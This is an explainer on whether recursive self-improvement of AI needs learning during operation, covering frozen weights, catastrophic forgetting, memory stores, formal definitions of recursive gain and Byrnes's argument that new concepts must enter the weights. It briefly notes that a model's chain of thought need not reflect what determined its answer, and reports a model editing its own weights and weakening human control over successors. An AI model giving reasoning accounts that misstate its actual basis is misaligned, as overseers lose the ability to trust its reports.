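# Whether recursive self-improvement of AI systems requires learning during operation

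## What recursive self-improvement is and why frozen models raise a question

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes further gains easier. The idea dates from the 1960s, and in 2026 several leading AI companies described it as near. They were referring to large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code. Developers stop changing these models after training, so nothing a model produces while in use changes the model itself. Researchers disagree over whether such a system can drive recursive self-improvement or must first be able to learn while in use.

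### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds the network long stretches of text, compares its predictions of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Everything the finished model has learned about grammar, chemistry or Python is stored in these weights. Further rounds of training follow, for instance on human ratings of the model's answers. The developer then releases the model, and after that the weights don't change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI publication Transformer, points out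 that telling a chatbot it did well changes none of them.

In use, the model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the text through all the layers is a forward pass. It ends in a score for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the next pass begins. Since the number of layers is fixed, only so much computation fits into a single pass. Models get round this by writing out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, which later passes can read. (The steps are working material and no reliable transcript: they need not reflect what determined the answer, a point that the Google DeepMind researcher Peter Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, takes from earlier experiments.)

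In one pass, a model can read only as much text as fits in its context window. For Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro, the limit was about two million tokens, or some 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A model can adapt a good deal to the text in its window without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given a few examples of a newly invented notation, for instance, it will often continue in that notation. Most working systems also have a scaffold, the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs tools and tests, stores files and determines whether to try again.

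Suppose a model in such a scaffold is trying to find out why a training run keeps stalling. After thirty failed attempts, it finds that two processes are writing to the same temporary file. During the session, the failed attempts are in the context window, so the model can avoid repeating them. The next day, a similar stall occurs in another project, and a new session opens with the same weights and an empty context window. The network computes the same scores for any given text as it would have before the first session, so the model has to start the search over.

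If the scaffold saved a one-line note about temporary files, the new session can read it and skip most of the search. Chatbots that seem to remember a user work the same way. Claude, Anthropic's model, draws on a separate database of earlier chats, much as it would read an attached file. After the thirty failures, though, a human engineer would probably also have some sense of where such faults tend to occur, even though nobody wrote it down.

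Developers freeze a model's weights partly because new training tends to overwrite what earlier training put into them, often so thoroughly that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself after every conversation would also be vulnerable to any user who wanted to corrupt it.

### From Good's machine to current usage

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

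The premises yield only one step, a machine that designs a better machine. An explosion needs many such steps, and their difficulty must not grow faster than the designers' ability. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, later recast the argument as a question about growth rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what return a system gets when it reinvests its cognitive ability in becoming more able.

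Decades after Good, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, once it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, treats Good's intelligence explosion and Schmidhuber's program as theoretical endpoints, proposed long before any system could plausibly attempt them.

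In both accounts, a machine keeps the improvements it gains. When the Gödel machine rewrites its code, it then runs the new code. Good held that both memory and meaning need a physical embodiment in an ultraintelligent machine, and he based his design ideas on a theory of how the brain achieves this. But his intelligence explosion does not require a machine to change itself. In his abstract, ultraintelligent machines design all the later machines, so each can pass its gains on to the machines it designs. This matters for language models because even the oldest version of the argument allowed for improvement through successive machines.

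People now use the term for both pictures and for other things. According to the July survey, they apply "self-improvement" to a model that revises its own draft, to training on data that a model generated, to agents that rewrite their own code, and to systems that carry out AI research. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some developers apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job unaided. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a strict definition, under which a system designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. The Japanese company Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and describes the lab's task as redesigning the AI development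 process with AI.

### One program, or a whole research process

People often picture recursive self-improvement as a single program editing itself, and something close to that has now been reported. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that they had given an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, with the usual training tools switched off, and let it edit the numbers directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 mathematics problems that it had not seen. The preprint covers one model family on one kind of task, and nobody seems to have replicated it. Every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate and the process was not recursive.

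At AI companies, by contrast, people use the current generation of models to write code and run experiments that produce the next generation. No model there edits itself while it works. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies have used AI this way for years and that this amounts to a kind of recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) partly supports this view. It describes weak improvement loops as arguably already under way, and its examples include automated searches for better network designs and the use of AI in chip design.

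A further question is how much of the work people still do. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped to make iron and railways carried the material for more track. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, and the post finds almost no public evidence of this in AI. The distinction is useful for arguments about human control, but it does not settle whether gains compound. Fan and Liu's model edited its weights with little human help and its gains did not compound, while gains in a laboratory full of human researchers could in principle compound a great deal.

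### When gains compound

Ordinary progress in AI can look recursive without being so. For example, a research agent may produce faster training code every week while its research process gets no better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that such agents improve artifacts, and that recursion begins when the research process works on itself. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a different survey from the July one with the same main title, likewise requires gains to strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. Wen finds this only in limited settings so far, with no reliable acceleration.

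Sunehag's notion of recursive gain makes the requirement exact. Take a system in state $r_t$, where the state is everything the system carries with it from one task to the next. Its task is to produce an improved successor. Write $w_r(q,\lambda)$ for the least work with which a system in state $r$ can achieve an improvement of size $q$, given at most $\lambda$ symbols of outside instruction. A round of improvement from $r_t$ to $r_{t+1}$ shows positive recursive gain if the old system helped to produce the new one, in the sense that altering some part of the old system would have changed the production of the new one, and if in addition

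$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q,\lambda) < w_{r_t}(q,\lambda).$$

In other words, the new system can make the next comparable improvement with less work than the old one needed. It also counts if the new system, with the same work and instructions, makes a larger improvement that the old one could not. Sunehag calls it recursive improvement when such gains continue over successive generations, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work.

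In this definition, "comparable" means that Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it. A fixed mark would become easier to reach simply because the starting system was better. A chess engine already rated 2200, for example, has no trouble producing one rated 2100. Suppose a system needs 1,000 hours of computing to produce a successor 5 percent better than itself. If the successor needs 900 hours to do the same for its own successor, the gain is recursive. If it needs 1,200, there is progress, possibly fast, but no recursive gain by this measure. If work comes in whole steps and the first improvement took $w_0$ of them, the work can fall at most $w_0 - 1$ times in a row with the same size of improvement and the same allowance of instructions. A long chain therefore has to produce larger gains at some point or draw on a different allowance.

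A very small program can meet the criterion. Sunehag's example, which involves no neural network and no intelligence explosion, is a search procedure that looks up words in an unordered catalogue. As it searches, it splits the entries into groups and saves them. Later searches can then begin with one of these saved groups instead of the whole catalogue. In a finite series of requests, each round takes less work than the last and makes two more words findable within a fixed search budget. If the first split made in a round is undone, the next round takes as much work as that one did. The gain comes entirely from the index the program keeps.

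A faster pace is weaker evidence of recursive gain than it seems. A hypothetical laboratory has 40 researcher-hours a day and computers that do 500 units of work a day. One new model takes 400 researcher-hours and 1,000 units. If people and machines can work fully in parallel, this takes ten days because researcher time is the limit. For the next model, AI agents do half of the human work but double the computation needed, so it takes 200 researcher-hours and 2,000 units, and is finished in five days. The pace has doubled, but so has the machine work per model, and whether this counts as recursive gain depends on whether one measures human work or machine work. The same caution applies to the finding by METR, an independent research organisation, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

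*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers compounding across the whole research effort. Progress becomes self-amplifying when a gain in AI research ability generates enough further research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The threshold depends on this balance, which includes the delay between a discovery and its use, and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. Whether the field has crossed the threshold matters a good deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds.

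### The puzzle

Under Sunehag's inequality, frozen models look like poor candidates for recursive self-improvement. If a session leaves no trace, the system's state is the same before and after it. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, and no recursive gain is possible, however good the session was. Longer thinking does not help because, in Sunehag's terms, it gives the same system a larger budget without changing what the system can do with any given budget.

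But this holds only if the system is the model alone. If the system also includes the model's files, its state changes with every note that the scaffold saves. If it includes the whole company, its state changes each time the developers train a new model on what the old one found. On any reading of recursive self-improvement, something has to last from one round to the next. The open question is whether it has to be a change in a model's weights during operation, or whether a written record or a retrained successor is enough.

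Commentators disagree about how serious an obstacle the lack of continual learning is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of this ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence agreed, as Transformer recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that the problem is easier than it looks, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to deliver the equivalent of human learning anyway, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the world without continual learning. Their remarks concern general intelligence and economic impact more than recursive self-improvement. A system that can't match a versatile employee might still be good enough at AI research to sustain recursive self-improvement.

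## What counts as learning during operation

Whether a system with fixed weights learns during use depends on where one looks for what it has learned. A discovery can end up in several places, which differ greatly in how long it lasts there and who benefits from it.

### Five places to keep a discovery

In the earlier example, a model traced a stalled training run to two processes writing to the same temporary file. At first, the finding exists only as text in the model's context window. The scaffold can copy it into an external record, such as a notes file or a searchable database. A person or the model can edit the scaffold's code so that every process gets its own temporary file. Software can adjust the model's weights while it is still in service, so that the model tends to suspect temporary files early on. Or the developer can add the session's transcript to the training data of the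 model's successor.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can use it | How much it holds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends or a summary replaces the text | That session only | A million tokens or more in some models, though they use long text unevenly | Almost nothing to write, but long text slows the model |
| External record | Until someone overwrites or deletes it | Any session, and any model, with access to it | As much as the disks hold, though a session can read only what fits in its window | Little to write, then a search at every use |
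| Scaffold's code | Until the next edit | Every session that runs in the scaffold | Whatever people or models can express as instructions or programs | Testing, since one edit can affect every later task |
| Weights changed during use | Until later training overwrites it or the operator restores the old weights | Every session that runs on the changed copy | More in larger models | Computing time, and great difficulty in undoing a single change |
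| A successor's weights | As long as the successor is in service, or longer if the next model learns it too | Everyone who uses the successor | More in larger models, and drawn from many deployments at once | A training run, and a wait until the successor is ready |

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the general trade-off. From weights to external memory to the context window, information gets easier to write and inspect, but recall becomes less reliable. When a session outgrows its window, for example, the scaffold usually condenses the older text, and the summary may omit the reason for a hard-won fix. A later session that sees only "each process has its own temporary file" might well remove the separate files as unnecessary.

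An external record has a different bottleneck, which is finding the right entry. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the record can grow without any change in the size of the model. But as it grows, a useful old note can rank so low in search results that no session ever reads it. The note is then intact but has no effect, which the paper calls functional forgetting.

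Knowledge in the weights is available in every forward pass without a search, and the model may apply it well beyond the case it was learned from. But once training has spread a lesson over millions of weights, it is hard to find, date or delete. As a compromise, some systems save the network's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading. Activations are quick to reuse, but only by the model that produced them, so a successor can use its predecessor's notes file but not its saved activations.

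Hou and colleagues distinguish learning in use from mere computation in use by whether its effects persist. This criterion rules out longer thinking and some weight changes. In test-time training, software updates some or all of a model's weights while the model works on a task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of updating a language model, includes a version that resets the weights after each input. That model carries nothing forward even though its weights change in use, so a plain text file saved between sessions retains more.

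### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with two weights is enough to show how new training can overwrite old. It takes two inputs and computes

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

with both weights starting at 0. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. The two weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally and stops at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The network outputs 1, and since only $w_1$ affects this case, training raises it to 3. Task B now comes out right, but task A gives 3 + 1 = 4.

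The network could have learned both tasks. It gets both right with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, and training on a mixture of A and B would have reached these values. Training on B alone did not reach them because, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, nothing in that training rewards keeping the old task's error low. The damage to task A also depends on how much the tasks overlap. If task B had instead been to output 4 for the inputs 1 and −1, training would have moved the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), and the network would still have output 2 for task A.

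Researchers dispute how much this matters in large language models. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on one set of instructions after another. The models got worse at domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and in the range from 1 to 7 billion weights, larger models lost more. Researchers using another benchmark found that such training also weakened models' safety behaviour.

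The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes the opposite view, that research on the subject spent years on the wrong problem. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if interference were severe. Wider networks forget less in image tasks, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less, as in the harmless version of task B. Often the network still contains the old knowledge, and retraining the last layers restores it. Hou and colleagues report findings that support this view. Some of the measured loss is recoverable, and in one study, mixing a small share of old text into the new kept the damage close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights.

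The pipeline argument is good, but it applies to developers who can mix in old data, run tests for weeks and discard a model that has got worse. An update straight after a working session has none of these safeguards. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining after every session is far too expensive and that fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to erode general abilities. More encouragingly for updates during operation, Hou and colleagues' survey also reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training on other people's examples. Of the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to settle on one close to the model's existing behaviour. So forgetting looks manageable for periodic retraining, but whether it is manageable for frequent small updates is an open question.

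An agent can get worse at one kind of task as it learns another, even when its model's weights don't change. Chen and colleagues gave agents a frozen model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and let them revise their own prompts, memory or code as they worked. In one sequence, the agents first did 50 tasks in which users left out details that the agent had to ask for, then 50 in which users supplied all the details and needless questions counted against the agent. A method that rewrites part of the standing instructions gained 15.5 percentage points on the first kind of task, then lost 13 of those points during the second block. Another method, which edits the whole workspace and keeps an edit only if it improves test results, retained its gain but finished two points below its starting level on the tasks with all the details.

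*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares both kinds of update, though only on a single model with 8 billion weights. When the subject changed from finance to biology, prompt rewriting lost nearly everything it had gained on finance. One method of weight training ended at or above its starting level on all three subjects in the sequence. But the same method forgot more than prompt rewriting when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 (out of 1), while the score for prompt rewriting fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Forgetting seems to occur in any store that many tasks share, whether it holds weights or text.

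### Definitions with and without weights

In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) formally defines a continually self-improving system. Yang assumes that the system consists of neural networks whose weights encode its knowledge, and that it is created by an expensive initial phase, pretraining. Such a system is continually self-improving if it meets three conditions.

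- P1: After pretraining it goes on acquiring "new knowledge built into its parametric weights", without catastrophically forgetting what it could already do.
- P2: It generates its own training signal, and learning from that signal brings continued improvement beyond what existing human-made signals provide.
- P3: It determines by itself which learning algorithm to apply to its training signals.

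Under P1, a system with permanently fixed weights is not continually self-improving, however much its notes, tools and results improve. This is true by definition, so it can't serve as evidence that recursive self-improvement needs weight updates. Yang presents the assumptions as limits on the class of systems the thesis studies, not as evidence for that claim, and the first assumption already places the system's knowledge in the weights.

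P1 also doesn't specify when the weights change. In the chapter on P1, Yang expands a small collection of documents into a much larger body of artificial text, then trains a model on it in a separate stage before anyone uses the model. A model that its developer retrained once a year could presumably meet P1 without learning during operation.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, starts from a more permissive definition. Write $\theta_n$ for the model's weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for everything the system keeps outside them (notes, skills, procedures) and $e_n$ for the experience available at that point. Learning is then an update

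$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

which may change the weights, the outside state or both. With a frozen model, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and only $s$ changes, and this still counts as continual learning. An agent with a good notes file therefore learns by this definition and fails P1.

In this notation, recursive self-improvement requires retained changes that improve $U$ itself, such as a better way of deciding which lessons to keep or of checking them. An agent that stores a thousand facts using the same procedure may get better at its tasks without getting better at learning.

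Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* also separates continual learning from recursive self-improvement, and adds that a system can have either without the other. The agent with the thousand facts shows that a system can learn without recursion. Recursion without learning is harder to make sense of, at least if continual learning means, as the newsletter describes it, that experience makes a system better next time. A system that has improved its way of improving, and kept the change, seems to fit that description.

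### Instance, deployment and line of models

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "the system" to mean different things. It can mean an instance, which is one running session with its weights and context window. It can mean a deployment, which is a model together with its scaffold and stored files, kept running for a user, team or company. Or it can mean a line of models, which is a series of successors together with the developer's process for training them.

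In an agent with a frozen model and a notes file, each instance adapts to what is in its context window and then ends. The deployment may still learn, if learning means keeping any lasting record that improves later work. Later models in the line learn nothing from the notes unless the developer trains on them. Two customers who start with the same model can end up with agents that behave differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* describes this as eroding the old assumption that a released model behaves the same way for all users and at all times.

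*Continual Learning Exam* ran 17 combinations of model and scaffold, all with frozen weights, through sequences of five related assignments. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished the whole sequence in 23.3 percent of cases. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned from its notes, because it mixes what the agent could do from the start with what it picked up along the way. To separate the two, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes comparing an agent that keeps its memory with the same agent after a reset. If both do equally well, the agent has stored notes but hasn't learned from them.

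Suppose that software fine-tunes the model every night on that day's transcripts. The weights stay constant during each working day, so no instance learns in the narrow sense, which requires the weights to change. The deployment does learn in this sense, because Monday's work changes the weights used on Tuesday. If the updates were yearly instead of nightly, the same procedure would look like training a successor, and no natural point separates the two. A workable rule is that weights change *in use* if the update arrives while the work that led to it is still under way. In a three-month research project, a nightly update meets this test, but an annual release does not.

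People often compare a frozen model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* does. Real patients can often still acquire motor skills, so a closer comparison is a scientist who can't learn even those but keeps a perfect notebook. She never learns anything herself, but she and her notebook together can make discoveries on Friday that depend on Monday's results, as a deployment can. A student who learned the field from her notebook would correspond to a successor.

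Even a perfect notebook falls short of a perfect memory. If she writes ten pages a day and needs two minutes to reread each one, then after 24 working days the rereading takes up all eight hours. She then has to depend on an index or summaries, which have the same weaknesses as in AI systems. It is also unclear whether rereading can restore an understanding that took her weeks to form. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it cannot do so in language models because, in his view, real understanding has to be in the weights.

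In the last case, each model stays frozen from release to retirement, and the developer trains the next one partly on records of its use. If no notes are stored, the instances and deployments keep nothing, but the line of models learns through its weights. In closely related work on P2, Yang asks whether a model trained on a fixed body of text can write further text that helps to train a better model, with no stronger model as teacher. Yang counts success as true self-improvement even though the model that improves is not the one that wrote the text, so the "self" here is the line of models.

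### Three claims

The question whether recursive self-improvement requires learning during operation thus contains three claims that are worth keeping apart.

- The weight-update claim: recursive self-improvement cannot continue over successive rounds unless the systems' weights change while they are in use and the changes retain what the systems have learned.
- The successor claim: it cannot continue unless discoveries reach the weights of later models, but retraining between deployments is enough to get them there.
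- The memory claim: it cannot continue unless systems can reuse some lasting record between tasks, but a record outside the weights is enough.

"Enough" refers only to keeping discoveries. Any such process also needs computing power and a reliable way to tell improvements from mistakes.

A process that meets one of the requirements in these claims also meets any weaker one. If a process meets the weight-update requirement, it also meets the successor requirement that discoveries reach the weights of later models, provided that an updated model counts as a later model. It then meets the memory requirement too, because weights that hold discoveries are a lasting record. So if recursive self-improvement needs one of these, it also needs any weaker one. But a line of frozen models with annual retraining meets the successor requirement without meeting the weight-update requirement, and a frozen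 agent with a notes file meets only the memory requirement.

The three claims conflict over what is sufficient for recursive self-improvement. If notes and code suffice, as the memory claim holds, the weight-update and successor claims are both false. If retraining is necessary and sufficient, as the successor claim holds, the memory and weight-update claims are false. A line of frozen models that sustained recursive self-improvement through retraining would refute the weight-update claim but not the successor claim, whereas an agent that sustained it with notes and code alone would refute both. Failures are harder to interpret. If agents with notes files stall, that counts against the memory claim, but it does not show that weights have to change during use, since a retrained successor might have continued from where they stopped.

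## The argument that new concepts must enter the weights

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that a language model can use a concept fluently only if its weights already contain that concept. If so, a model with frozen weights couldn't develop a new field of science, even with a longer context window or a better notes file. Byrnes said this doesn't make language models stupid or prove that they could never scale to superintelligence.

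If Byrnes is right, the memory claim is false for any recursive self-improvement that depends on new concepts. The successor claim could still be true, because his argument requires only that new concepts be in the weights, and a developer could put them there by retraining. Byrnes also doubts that models could train new concepts into themselves, but that is a separate argument about successors. His argument about weights supports the weight-update claim only if we also assume that the research can't wait for the next training run.

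### Imitating a learner

Byrnes starts from the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards instead of examples. For each screen $s$ and possible move $a$, the network computes $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the points still to come. After a move that earns $r$ points and leads to screen $s'$, the training code adjusts the weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to

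$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. The network itself supplies the second term, so every update depends on the results of earlier ones. The program starts with random moves and can become good at a game without ever having watched anyone play it.

For Byrnes, programs like this and the human brain are the central examples of continual learning. They acquire new ways of dealing with the world as well as new facts, and they can build each thing they learn on what they learned before. Now suppose that developers record every move of a deep Q-network from its first random ones to its expert ones, and train a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all large language models) to predict them. They freeze the transformer and let it play. Would it keep getting better over the next ten million moves, as the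 Q-network would? Byrnes thinks not, for these reasons:

1. To keep improving in the same way, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of the Q-network's further updates.
2. Its own weights are fixed, so it would have to keep track of the Q-network's changing weights in its activations.
3. Training picks out the best imitation among the functions that a transformer's forward pass can compute. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the Q-network's learning procedure, but a transformer can't.
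4. No forward pass can practically reproduce millions of updates to a large network, each of which depends on the one before.
5. So the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, with code that changes actual weights.

Byrnes says that ten thousand passes with a chain of thought would make no difference. In the discussion that followed, he extended the conclusion from imitation to reinforcement learning. He needs this extension because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and an argument about imitation alone would not cover those models.

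Recursive self-improvement requires less than the first step assumes. A research model needs some way to build on its own results, but it doesn't have to copy how the Q-network or any other particular learner learns. A quite different procedure that suits a transformer might be enough. Byrnes also concedes that frozen models can imitate a small number of weight updates, and cites 2022 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. He thinks future models might match what a sealed-off group of human geniuses could do in one minute, but not what they could do in a hundred years.

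A simplified calculation shows why a few updates are easy for a transformer and a million are not. Take a one-layer network $y = Wx$ that starts with $W = 0$, and train it on examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on half the squared error gives

$$W_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In a transformer, the layers exchange information between tokens through attention. The current token has a query $q$, the software compares it with a stored key $k_i$ for each earlier token, and the output is a mixture of the stored values $v_i$, weighted by how well the keys match. In the simplest version, linear attention, the output is

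$$\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q.$$

If the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are $\eta y_i$, the sum in brackets equals $W_1$. The frozen network in effect builds a weight matrix from the text in the context window and applies it to the query.

A second gradient step needs the errors that remain after the first, $y_i - W_1 x_i$, so it has to happen in a later layer. Suppose the only example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$, and $\eta$ is one half. The weight then goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, one layer at a time. Ten layers bring it within 0.002 of the right answer, which is enough for this problem. But by this method a transformer with 100 layers can take only about 100 steps per pass, and the Q-network needs about a million.

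### A textbook on an unknown subject

Byrnes's other argument is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on copying a particular learner. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that builds on it from the training text, then train a language model from scratch on the rest. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and let it reason in writing for any length of time. Byrnes strongly predicts that this would not be enough for the model to answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly and take the subject further.

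Linear algebra suits the purpose because its concepts depend heavily on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ such that $Mv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. Understanding this requires knowing what a matrix does to a vector. To find $\lambda$, the reader solves $\det(M - \lambda I) = 0$, which requires knowing about determinants, the identity matrix $I$, and the fact that a matrix with determinant zero sends some nonzero vector to zero. For a reader without these concepts, a sentence from the middle of the book only connects meaningless words.

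A human student in this position needs weeks or months of learning before she can easily understand sentences that once made no sense to her. Byrnes attributes this to changes in her brain and thinks her notes are incidental. If she could send her finished notes back to herself at the start of the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material.

A frozen model, he argues, can't make the same progress, because each forward pass meets the text afresh. Write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the activations at token $t$ after layer $l$. In a standard transformer,

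$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big),$$

so each layer works only with what the layer below it produced, at the same token or earlier ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes 30 layers to work out what a matrix is, 30 more for matrix multiplication and another 30 for determinants. A model with 80 layers then never gets to determinants. A longer textbook doesn't help, since it adds tokens but no layers. If layer 70 arrives at something useful at one token, layer 5 can't use it at the next.

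### Replies and answers

One critic in the discussion, who thought that scaling up current methods might plausibly produce real continual learning, made three objections. The first was that stored activations can serve the same purpose as updated weights. As a model processes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and the computation for every later token uses them. If the model writes a good explanation of matrices, the cache then contains a representation of matrices that wasn't there before. The critic saw little difference in principle between the effect of this on the next token and the effect of a change in the weights.

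The linear attention formula supports this to a limited extent, but Byrnes replied that the cache has layers too. The cache entries for layer 4 reflect only the few layers of processing below it, and only deep layers can access the results of deep processing. The critic agreed and relied on the second objection to avoid this problem.

One objection to this argument is that written reasoning carries results from a model's last layers back to its first. When a model writes that a matrix can be thought of as a transformation of space, its late layers choose those words, and its early layers can read them on the next passes. By the end of the sentence, even the early layers might hold a rich representation of the idea.

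Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The textbooks in the context window presumably already explain that a matrix transforms space, and if the model couldn't understand their explanation, it won't understand its own version either. He even claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

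This is a very strong claim, and it may not be the one he needs. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A model that follows the textbook's recipe can write $\det(M - \lambda I) = (2-\lambda)^2 - 1$ on one line, set it to zero on the next, and get $\lambda = 1$ or $3$ on the third. Each line requires one rule, so no single pass has to contain the whole idea of an eigenvector. Byrnes would say, with some justice, that the model is following rules without understanding them. On a hard problem, the difficulty is seeing that eigenvectors are relevant at all, and it is much less clear that a model can split that insight into small written steps. So the argument depends on how much of research a model can break into such steps, and we can't determine that from the number of layers alone.

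The third objection was that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations it can use itself. The model might learn which analogies work for it and write several explanations of the same idea for later passes to choose from. It might also learn to notice when it has failed to understand something and look for a better passage. The critic admitted that this could be messy and extremely inefficient, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra has also been messy and inefficient.

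Byrnes thinks training of any kind is the wrong place to look for such an ability. He expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will be an explicit algorithm that updates weights. The critic became somewhat less confident that a good enough explanation could exist, but still thought it plausible for near-future models. He granted that current models are bad at forming new concepts in context, that pretraining may not give them the ability, and that purpose-built learning methods might be needed before AI can automate AI research. He also doubted that AI research needs many new concepts. In a related exchange, another participant said that he had long doubted in-context learning, but that relying on this view had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

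Byrnes also offered some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests to him that models depend on having the concepts in their weights. People who do very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas, and models have more trouble with large private codebases that resemble nothing on the internet. This evidence fits his theory, but it would also fit the theory that frozen models learn new concepts slowly and unreliably. Companies would pay for data in either case. Byrnes also remarked that models had not been producing new conceptual frames in mathematics, but he said this before current models produced some of their mathematical results.

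It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Byrnes's argument. One commenter observed that models now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, including finding their way around unfamiliar code, and that ten years ago people might have used the same argument to call this impossible. Byrnes replied that this isn't learning, because a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but he could say the same about almost any success of a model trained on most of what people have written. Experimenters could avoid this problem by testing a model on a subject held out of its training, because they would know in advance what is new to the model.

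### What complexity theory adds

The limit on serial steps has an exact counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can compute everything that a transformer with limited numerical precision computes in a single forward pass.

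TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists, but it probably doesn't include tracking five cups through a long series of arbitrary rearrangements. Each rearrangement applies to the order the previous one left, and no known shortcut fits all of them into a fixed number of layers. The exclusion is only probable because nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹, which contains it, though most specialists believe the two differ.

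A chain of thought removes this obstacle. The model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, and each line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps grows from about $L$ to about $TL$, so 80 layers and 10,000 tokens allow about 800,000 steps instead of 80. If the number of written tokens can grow as some power of the input's length, transformers can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

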